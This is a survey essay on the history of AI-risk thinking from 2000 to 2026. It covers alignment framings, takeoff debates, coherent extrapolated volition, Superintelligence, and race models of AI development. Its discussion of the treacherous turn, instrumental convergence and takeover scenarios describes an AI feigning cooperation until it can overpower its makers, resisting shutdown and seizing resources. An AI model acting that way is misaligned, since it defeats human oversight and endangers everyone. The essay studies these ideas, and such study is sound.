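# From alignment as the whole problem to many conditions: how thinking about AI risk changed, 2000–2026

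## What it means to call alignment the whole problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The first writers to take up the dangers of very capable AI, from about 2000 onwards, treated alignment as nearly the whole problem. They expected the first machine far more capable than people to determine the future largely by itself, so nearly everything depended on the goals its makers gave it. From about 2017 a research field grew up around the politics and regulation of AI, and by 2023–2025 many researchers were listing conditions that must all be met, with alignment as only one of them. Others still think that alignment decides the outcome. It is harder to tell whether the change came from better arguments or from a change in who was arguing.

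This change in thinking took place among researchers, funders and people on online forums who are concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

Many people who study harm from AI are outside that circle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field of AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In practice, they find, its members often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy and the private concentration of power as marginal or outside their field. The change of mind happened within this narrower group, because a scholar who had spent a decade on the concentration of power,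 for example, never had much reason to think that alignment was the whole problem.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses the word in much the same way. Usage in industry is similar. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, gives the common view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence is far beyond that point.

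Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take days or decades. People who expect it to be short usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and capability climbs rapidly. The speed of takeoff affects how many actors will matter. After a very fast takeoff, a single developer, or its machine, might hold a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to take complete control of the world) and set up a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top). A gradual takeoff makes it more likely that many systems and owners share power, in which case one well-behaved machine would have much less effect on the outcome.

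AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, and the study of them. Examples include a licensing law for large models, an international treaty, and a company's own rule about when to stop a training run.

People have used "alignment" in both a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users intend, whatever that is, so a system that faithfully helps its owner rig an election counts as aligned. Cotra argues for keeping the word narrow in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, because perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which isn't enough to make AI good for the world. In the broad sense, an aligned system pursues human values as a whole, or even the values humanity would arrive at after long reflection. Nick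 Bostrom's term "the control problem", which refers to ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers want, is close to the narrow sense. This report uses the narrow sense from here on.

The choice of definition matters because two people who expect exactly the same events over the next fifty years can still disagree about whether alignment is enough for a good future. Suppose one means by "aligned" a machine that obeys its owner, and the other means a machine that carries out humanity's considered wishes. The second will say that a good future follows almost automatically from alignment, which is nearly true on that definition, and the first will deny it.

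### One formula for both views

Two positions run through the whole debate. On the single-condition framing, if people solve alignment, the rest will very probably go well. On the multi-condition framing several things must go right, and alignment alone leaves a large risk. Both fit into one line:

P(good outcome) = P(aligned) × P(everything else goes right, given aligned)

P stands for probability. The first factor is the chance that the AI systems that matter turn out aligned. The second is the chance that, if they do, people also avoid the other ways of ruining the future. Alignment is the whole problem when the second factor is close to 1. Someone who puts it at 0.5 has a multi-condition view, however serious they think the alignment problem is.

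Strictly, the expression should have another term for the chance that things go well even though the systems are misaligned. Leaving it out assumes that this chance is negligible. Most people on both sides of the debate would accept that as a rough approximation, though anyone who thinks misaligned machines might still treat humans decently would want to include the term. Treating "aligned" as a single event is also a simplification. It works if one machine takes charge, but if hundreds of developers build powerful systems, anyone using the expression has to decide whether a rogue system from the two-hundredth developer counts as a failure of the first factor or the second.

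The formula is useful mainly for seeing where an improvement would do the most good. If the chance of alignment is 0.4 and the second factor is 0.95, the chance of a good outcome is 0.38. Raising the chance of alignment to 0.5 would bring this to 0.475, a gain of 0.095. Raising the second factor to 1, so that nothing else can go wrong, would bring it from 0.38 to only 0.40, a gain of 0.02. If the second factor is instead 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is 0.20. Raising the chance of alignment by 0.1 then adds 0.05, while raising the second factor by the same amount adds 0.04. The table has these two cases and two more. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

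| P(aligned) | Second factor | P(good outcome) | Gain from raising P(aligned) by 0.1 | Gain from raising the second factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.095 | 0.02 (by 0.05, to its maximum of 1) |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 (by 0.1) |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.005 (by 0.1) |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 (by 0.1) |

The first two rows differ in how much the second factor can still rise. Each hundredth added to it raises the product by 0.004 in both rows, because that gain depends only on the chance of alignment, which is the same in both. But a second factor of 0.95 can rise by only five hundredths, so work on war, tyranny and the other problems can add at most 0.02. The claim that alignment is the whole problem rests on this limit.

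In the third row the second factor is 0.5, as in a plainly multi-condition view, but work on alignment is still ten times as valuable as work on anything else, because alignment is so unlikely. A pessimist can therefore agree that a dozen other things might go wrong and still say that everyone should work on alignment. "Alignment comes first" and "alignment is the whole problem" are different claims, but people who make the first can sound exactly like people who make the second. The fourth row shows the opposite case, in which someone who has become optimistic about alignment will turn to the other dangers without having changed their mind about how large those dangers are. So when a researcher moves from alignment to, say, the concentration of power, we can't tell from the move alone which factor they have revised.

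Comparing the rows also assumes that a gain of a tenth takes the same resources on either factor, which may not be true. Ten more researchers might make a lot of progress on a neglected problem and hardly any on a crowded one, and a large but hopeless problem is a poor place to spend money. An argument about what to work on needs to account for the resources each gain would take, and the formula omits them.

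In 2023 Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, published his guesses about the chances of various bad outcomes from AI, which the forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into diagrams. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounts for 22 of those percentage points, with 15 for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later one by the smarter systems that those systems build. Another 9 points are for most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The last 15 are for other failures during a period of accelerated change, such as driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

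Christiano did not state his guesses as the two factors, but they convert easily if a takeover stands in for misalignment and a "good outcome" is anything short of an irreversible mess. The first factor is then 0.78 and the total is 0.54, which makes the second factor about 0.69. Preventing every takeover, with the second factor unchanged, would add about 0.15 to the chance of a good outcome, and preventing everything else would add 0.24. These guesses are very rough, too rough for the difference between 22 points for takeover and 24 for the rest to be meaningful, but 0.69 is still far below 0.95. Christiano thought that about half of the danger lay outside alignment, even though alignment was his own job.

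The size of the second factor depends heavily on what counts as good. Christiano sets a low threshold, which a mediocre future would pass if people could still repair it. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, sets a much higher one. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes one prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, whether from human extinction or from a takeover by misaligned AI. He explores the alternative of making good futures better, because a future without catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible.

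*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a similar formula, in which the expected value of the future is approximately the product of Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss does not occur. These factors do not match those in the alignment formula. If an engineered pandemic killed everyone in a world of perfectly obedient machines, that would be a failure of Surviving in Forethought's formula, but it would fall under the second factor in the alignment formula. Flourishing is also an amount of value, while that second factor is a probability. A reader can accept that avoiding extinction depends almost entirely on alignment and still agree with MacAskill, who writes in Forethought's *Should we aim for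 flourishing over mere survival?* that more is at stake in flourishing than in survival. Much apparent disagreement about whether alignment is "enough" probably arises because people have different goals in mind.

### Diagnosis and remedy

The two factors describe what can go wrong, but not who should do what about it. Writers on AI risk have often failed to distinguish the danger, such as machines with the wrong goals, a war or a coup, from the remedy, which may be laboratory research, legislation, diplomacy or something else.

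In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding writes that altruists who work on AI risk sometimes take "a rather quick step" from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the position that the best way to prevent bad outcomes is technical safety research aimed at fast takeoff scenarios. He objects that people assume the position follows, when the premise is compatible with many other practical positions. He doesn't claim that this is the most common view, or even that it is unreasonable. He is right that the premise isn't enough. The conclusion requires at least three more beliefs: that takeoff will be fast, that misalignment is the main danger in a fast takeoff, and that technical research is the best way to reduce that danger. A person could hold the first two and reject the third.

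Someone can believe that misalignment is the only great danger and still favour a political remedy, as many people do. One such remedy is a pause in the development of more capable AI. According to Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause*, the main motive for a pause is that safety research lags well behind what humans would need to stay in control as AI advances, so this research and related work such as governance need time to catch up. This diagnosis is largely technical, since nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control, but a pause of any length would need governments, or at least an agreement among competing companies. If a campaign for a pause bought enough time to raise the chance of alignment from 0.4 to 0.5, its whole benefit would come from that increase, even if the campaigners had done no technical work.

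The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone who worries mostly about terrorists using obedient machines, rather than about misaligned goals, may still do technical work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, for example, researchers testing whether a language model can produce instructions for making dangerous chemical compounds, and developers screening a model's inputs and outputs while it is in use.

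Laws, treaties and engineering can each raise either factor, so the second should not be called "the governance factor". For the same reason, the remedies people pursue are weak evidence of what they think the problem is. For instance, we would expect more people to work on AI policy if the community had come to fear war and tyranny as much as misalignment, but also if its members feared misalignment exactly as before and had lost confidence that researchers could solve it in time.

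## Why the first superintelligence was expected to decide everything, 2000–2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom gave the fullest early argument for the single-condition framing. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom is a philosopher who worked at Oxford for most of this period. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful", which made it crucial to give it human-friendly motivations. The argument in full has five steps:

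1. An intelligence explosion is fast, and it happens inside one project.
2. The resulting lead gives that project, or its machine, a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The leader uses the advantage to form a singleton.
4. Most of the goals the machine might have are bad for humans.
5. So the goals of the first superintelligence settle the future.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) points out that writers on the subject have rarely laid the argument out explicitly. Its own reconstruction concludes only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. This is enough to justify worry, but the claim that alignment is nearly everything also requires that one machine would probably end up in charge. The steps about the explosion, the advantage and the singleton are meant to establish this. If they hold, the machine's goals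 settle the future, whether those goals are good or bad. The claim that most goals are bad explains why this is alarming.

### Fast growth inside one project

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from this idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default case a single "seed" AI, a program designed to improve itself, that becomes superintelligent. He told designers to plan for it to reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, partly because engineers should prepare for the hardest case and partly because he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely. He proposed, as one safeguard, a counter that would halt the system if it improved itself unusually fast, for example by making 50,000 improvements within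 24 hours when it normally made 1,000 a day. The program should check the counter after every improvement, since an hourly check might come too late.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reduced the question of speed to one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard each further improvement is to get. If the system does all the work on itself, the effort is proportional to its intelligence, and with constant recalcitrance its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom expected the takeoff to last between minutes and a few years, and thought one lasting decades was less likely. He expected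 it to be local because he thought that at some point, which he called the crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else did.

In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared an AI's self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones on average, the chain dies out after about 1,670 improvements, but at 1.0006 it can continue indefinitely. A tiny difference in the system could therefore determine whether a program stalls or takes off. The comparison illustrates well how a sudden change could come without warning, but not how fast the growth would be. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which is over three years if a round takes a day and about a second if it takes a millisecond.

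There are also reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise. Vold and Harris cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that all forms of intelligence may face a "wall of complexity" because the difficulty of the problems grows exponentially. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who listed obstacles such as a shortage of the resources needed for upgrades, or a system with no inclination to improve itself. The usual reply to that last obstacle is that being smarter helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to improve itself. This reply doesn't address Bengio's suggestion, because a machine with a reason to become smarter may still be unable to do so.

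If the explosion is slow, developers can watch weaker systems fail and correct them, and rivals have time to catch up. If it is fast but happens across the whole economy, people lose the time to make corrections, but no single machine gets ahead of all the others. Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later traced much of Bostrom's case to the assumption of a sudden jump.

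### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argued for this second possibility in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. MIRI later published the debate as a book. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could speed up economic growth enormously, but he denied that one small team would go from obscurity to world domination while everyone else made no progress.

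He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make still better tools, until it can take over a large part of the economy. He thought investors would be right to laugh at this plan, and he compared it with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had set out to use computer tools to make better computer tools. His ideas were excellent, but other people took them up and his team did not come to dominate anything.

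Hanson also looked at long-run growth. By his rough estimates, human foragers doubled their numbers about every 250,000 years, farming economies doubled about every thousand years, and industrial economies double about every fifteen. Another jump of that size might cut the doubling time to weeks. But the pioneers of each new era had kept a smaller share of the gains than those of the era before, because neighbours copied them, traded with them and hired away their people. Britain industrialised first and grew rich, and other countries followed within decades. Hanson expected the same with AI. In his view, a capable mind consists mostly of accumulated knowledge rather than a single brilliant design, so teams that traded parts and knowledge would progress faster than a team that worked alone.

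Yudkowsky replied that these comparisons left out what was new. In every era of Hanson's series, human brains did the inventing, and those brains stayed about the same. Engelbart's tools improved only part of the work. If tools eliminate a tenth of a job, the job still takes nine-tenths as long. A machine that redesigns its own mind improves the mind that does all the work. Yudkowsky imagined a chip company whose engineers run on the chips they design. If they double the speed of their chips in 18 months, they then think twice as fast, so an equally hard second doubling takes nine months, the third takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series fits into three years. He thought that self-improvement would tend either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, and that only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce steady growth.

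He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same basic plan, but only humans have gone to the Moon. Natural selection produced this difference without foresight and without speeding up, so small changes in the design of a mind can apparently have huge effects.

Neither persuaded the other. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's abstractions had no track record, whereas economists had tested theirs against data on growth. Yudkowsky thought that past data were a poor guide to a process with a new causal structure, and that one could make only rough qualitative predictions about it. I. J. Good's feedback loop is compatible with both views, because it could operate in one laboratory or across ten thousand firms that trade with one another. Who is right depends on whether the important advances are a few insights that one team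 can keep to itself or a large body of knowledge that spreads to others. The example of human evolution is weaker on this point than it looks, because humans overtook chimpanzees as a species of many competing groups, and chimpanzees couldn't copy them or buy their inventions.

If Hanson was right, giving good goals to the first machine would achieve much less. He put more trust in laws and property rights that humans and machines would share.

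### From a lead to a singleton

A project that pulled ahead would still have to turn intelligence into power over the physical world. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that solved protein folding. It could design proteins, order custom DNA from commercial laboratories and use the products to bootstrap nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He concluded that the first self-modifying AI of more than human intelligence would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of natural proteins, and no such nanotechnology followed. That weakens the example somewhat, but designing new molecular machines is harder than predicting protein shapes, and Yudkowsky had a far more capable system in mind.

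Bostrom asked how large a lead one project would need to gain a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and rivals in other strategic technologies have often been months or a few years apart. A lead of a few months is enough for one project to finish a takeoff lasting days before the next project begins, but if takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at once. A takeoff of months or years could go either way. If no project gets a decisive advantage, the leader has to bargain with the others, and deterrence, treaties and alliances matter much as they do between states.

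An actor might also have a decisive advantage and not use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and its leaders did not try to conquer the world, though it is debatable whether they could have. Bostrom thought a machine would be less restrained. Governments dislike large gambles, have to keep many factions together and often value extra resources much less once they have plenty, whereas an AI might want as many resources as it could get and have no internal opposition.

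In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that even a benevolent machine would have reason to take charge. He considered a future in which each new superintelligence sets up its own domain. Most of them are good, but "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades", an aggressor that destroys everyone without impregnable defences. If defence is stronger than attack, rulers could torture their subjects inside a sealed domain while nobody outside could intervene. He proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would let people live as they liked but make it physically impossible to harm someone without their consent. If no singleton forms, his argument counts against the sufficiency of alignment, because one well-behaved machine can't guarantee a good future while others keep appearing.

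Each step in this chain lowers the probability of the whole. Someone who gives a probability of 0.8 to a fast local explosion, 0.8 to a decisive advantage after one, and 0.8 to a singleton after that, gives only 0.51 to all three. Yudkowsky did not base the case for his work entirely on high probabilities. He wrote that, on strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence with power over billions of lives should count for as much as the certainty of an AI that controls city traffic, though he added that he wasn't a strict arithmetical utilitarian. This is a decent argument for working on alignment first, but it gives no reason to think that little else could go wrong.

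### What the machine would probably want

Bostrom supported the claim about bad goals with two theses, both of which Vold and Harris discuss. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have a trivial goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, including self-preservation, greater intelligence and more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems has a use for the matter in human bodies and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

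Orthogonality shows only that bad goals are possible. To argue that most possible goals are bad, the early writers relied on how narrow the range of good ones is. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined developers who train an AI to make humans smile and get a machine that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The machine's goal fits everything the developers rewarded, and they never thought to rule this result out. A critic can object that developers do not pick goals at random, so the share of bad goals among all possible goals says little about the goals that careful training produces. If the critic is right, the singleton's goals still settle the future, but good goals are easier to get, and attention should shift to who chooses them.

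Bostrom argued that testing might not reveal an AI's bad goals, because of what he called the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals has reason to cooperate, because its makers would shut it down if it didn't. As it gets smarter, it understands this better and behaves better. Once it is strong enough to overpower them, it stops cooperating. Years of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of good goals. The argument assumes that the AI becomes able to deceive its makers before anyone catches a clumsier version trying, which is more plausible if capability rises quickly. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that "we will only get one chance", since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

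He divided possible answers to the control problem into limiting what a system can do, such as by confining it or stunting its abilities, and shaping what it wants. He thought limits could help for a while, but a superintelligence would probably find a way around them, so everything would ultimately depend on what it wanted.

### Why the other dangers could wait

Both writers thought AI was one danger among several. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's list of eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, which ranked badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most probable. Yudkowsky argued that people should still solve AI first, because safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. In the formula's terms, the aligned AI itself was supposed to raise the chance that everything else goes right to nearly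 1.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains why this was attractive as a plan. He sorted strategies by whether they need cooperation from everyone, a majority, or only a small group. If the first superintelligence can protect the world from later ones, a small group that builds it well can succeed while everyone else carries on as before. He also considered an easier case, in which institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that people could take back. Humanity would then depend on those institutions instead of on the first machine.

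He also considered races between developers, and in 2001 he saw them as a minor problem. He guessed that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort of building it, so a careless project would gain little by skipping that work. This would change if computing power became so abundant that developers could evolve an AI by brute force. Making the AI safe would then take more effort than building it, and a project that skipped this work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

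He thought laws would do more harm than good. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. A ban would give the lead to countries or groups that ignored it, while cheaper computing kept making AI easier to build.

Yudkowsky also had an answer to what people usually fear most, concentrated power. He argued that humans abuse power because they evolved to do so, and that a designed mind need not have the tendency. Nor would a friendly AI be its makers' tool, because it would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else. This idea is much broader than alignment in the narrow sense. It already included the choice of values and independence from the owner, which is part of why the rest of the problem looked small.

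### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a machine is to take charge of the world, someone has to decide whose values it serves. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree.

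He explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Extrapolating the volition of all humanity means making corrections like this for everyone, including corrections to moral views they would abandon after reflection. The machine has to keep track of how uncertain the result is, how much people's wishes contradict themselves, and how hard it would be to explain the result to people as they are now. The strength and consistency of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and consistent wish of 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused preference of 60%. The machine should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

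CEV was only a starting point, and the AI might replace it with something else entirely if people's extrapolated wishes favored that. Yudkowsky considered letting one trusted person, the Last Judge, see the predicted outcome and veto it. He also wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to fight over the AI. A programmer who wrote his own creed into it would give everyone else a reason to stop him, but if the AI were based on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, each faction could hope that people would come round to its view if they were wiser.

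When readers asked what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI, Yudkowsky answered that the solar system would end up covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an. He argued that without a technical solution, the builders' intentions would not affect the outcome, and that well-meaning university researchers were far more likely to build an AI first. He found arguments about the machine's values so distracting that members of his mailing list had to donate to the Singularity Institute before speculating about what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would decide. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass lasting until the Singularity.

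CEV removes the motive to fight only among people who already want to be fair. Yudkowsky's own example of someone who doesn't is Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky's main response to people like Dennis was to assume that anyone foolish enough to choose terrible values would also fail at the technical work. That may be true while the technical problem takes rare genius, but it is much less convincing once someone publishes a working method, because Dennis can then hire people to apply it.

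Yudkowsky's argument needed an answer at this point, but CEV was a sketch that he did not fully trust. If only 20% of people turned out to care about being good, the other 80% might vote to exclude them, and he saw no way to rule this out in advance that didn't amount to taking over the world. He also warned that he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

### How much else is in *Superintelligence*

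Readers remember *Superintelligence* mainly for the control problem, which matches the book's emphasis. Most of its fifteen chapters lead up to a single superintelligence, explain why its goals would probably be bad, or discuss how to control it and what values to give it. The chapter on multipolar outcomes and the one on strategy, which covers races and cooperation, together make up about a fifth of the main text.

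Bostrom's multipolar chapter is the hardest to reconcile with the view that alignment was the whole problem. He compares human workers with horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, as machines came to do their work more cheaply. If owners can copy digital workers at will, wages may fall to the cost of running a computer, and people without capital could be left with nothing. Competition might go on to favour minds without joy or even consciousness, leaving a highly productive economy with nobody in it to benefit. All of this could happen even if alignment in the narrow sense succeeded and every machine obeyed its owner. Bostrom also thought that a world of many powers might later give way to a singleton.

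The strategy chapter is closer to the single-condition view. Bostrom argued that competing projects have reason to spend less on safety, which he and two colleagues had modelled formally in 2013, and that collaboration would let them slow down and share what they learn. Here coordination matters mostly because it makes a solution to the control problem more likely. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before something like advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came, but if it went well, it could deal with many of the other risks.

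Bostrom's common good principle goes further. People should develop superintelligence, he writes, "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could start by promising everyone an equal share of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The principle is needed even if control succeeds, since a perfectly controlled superintelligence could still serve only a handful of shareholders. But Bostrom gives it only a few pages and relies largely on developers accepting it early, while nobody knows who will win and a promise to share costs little.

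"Whole problem" is therefore too strong a label for *Superintelligence*. Bostrom recognised several ways a world with obedient machines could still go wrong, but he gave them much less space than the control problem because he thought a single system would probably come out ahead. The label fits Yudkowsky's early plan better, though even he discussed races and the choice of values. Wei Dai, a long-time participant in these discussions, later made a similar claim about the early writers in general.

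## Race models and the founding of AI governance research, 2009–2019

Yudkowsky's early plan relied on a careful group finishing first. If a careless group could save time by skipping safety work, someone would have to address the competition between groups as well as the design of the machine. Researchers close to Yudkowsky and Bostrom began working on this problem in 2009. Within ten years, their work had grown into a separate research field whose members worried about much more than races.

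### Arms control for an intelligence explosion

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, wrote the first paper on the subject, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). It started from a dispute about regulation. Some writers wanted governments to slow AI down to allow time to make intelligent machines safe. Enthusiasts for the technology answered that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman discussed how the case of AI differs from that of nuclear weapons.

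He and Stuart Armstrong developed the comparison two years later. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought a small lead would matter far more in AI than in most military technology, where a country that lags slightly can still deter its rivals with older weapons. During an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind might lag by many generations of technology, and the leader might then be able to disarm it safely, even of its nuclear weapons.

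Shulman and Armstrong also thought that AI would be dangerous to develop as well as to use. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. Shulman and Armstrong were fairly optimistic about the technical side, and found it "very probable" that a careful, centralised effort with plenty of time could avoid an accident. They worried that a race might not allow that time, because the winner would get most of the benefit while all of humanity shared the risk. More computing power, for example, would let a state run its AI systems faster or in more copies, which would speed up its research but make detailed human supervision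 impossible, so the states that thought least about the danger would tend to lead.

An AI treaty would be worth more than a nuclear one, but harder to get. Bomb-making needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member state. Governments can punish a country that secretly builds a bomb, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. The expected economic gains from AI are also so large that few governments would want to restrict it because of a distant danger.

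Shulman and Armstrong suggested one way out. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone else and take the later steps slowly. This is close to Yudkowsky's hope for the first machine, except that states would be in charge. Shulman and Armstrong recognised that a national monopoly on the technology might lead to permanent totalitarianism. As early as 2011, then, two researchers from the circle most worried about misaligned machines had described a lasting disaster that could happen even if AI systems did what their operators wanted.

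### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the mathematical model promised in the 2011 abstract. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

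A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which outweighs any difference in skill if µ is 0.1 but only a small difference if µ is 10.

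Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In one case, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard AI would be to build.

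If both teams begin with a safety level of 0.9 and one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team reasons the same way. As safety falls, winning is worth less, and at a level of 0.5 the gain and the loss are equal. The two teams end up with a 50% chance of disaster, although either could have chosen complete safety. In general, each team chooses s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

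If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a stronger team has room for more precautions. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is half of x. Teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.25. After safety is subtracted from capability, the stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 0.6.

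If both teams know both capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the team behind it. Its lead is 0.3, so the second team can win only by setting its safety at least 0.3 below the leader's. At full enmity the second team gets nothing from the leader's success and will undercut the leader whenever it can. The leader therefore drops to 0.3, where its rival would need a safety level of zero to catch up, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. With enmity at 0.5 the leader can stay at 0.6. The second team could catch up by dropping to 0.3, but a 0.3 chance of its own success, worth 1, is no better for it than a 0.6 chance of the leader's success, worth 0.5. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity.

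Those figures are for one pair of teams. Averaging over every capability the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

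The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill plays a larger role. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong team skimps on safety if another is close behind. Which of these last two cases is more dangerous depends on the model's parameter values, as the second and third rows show.

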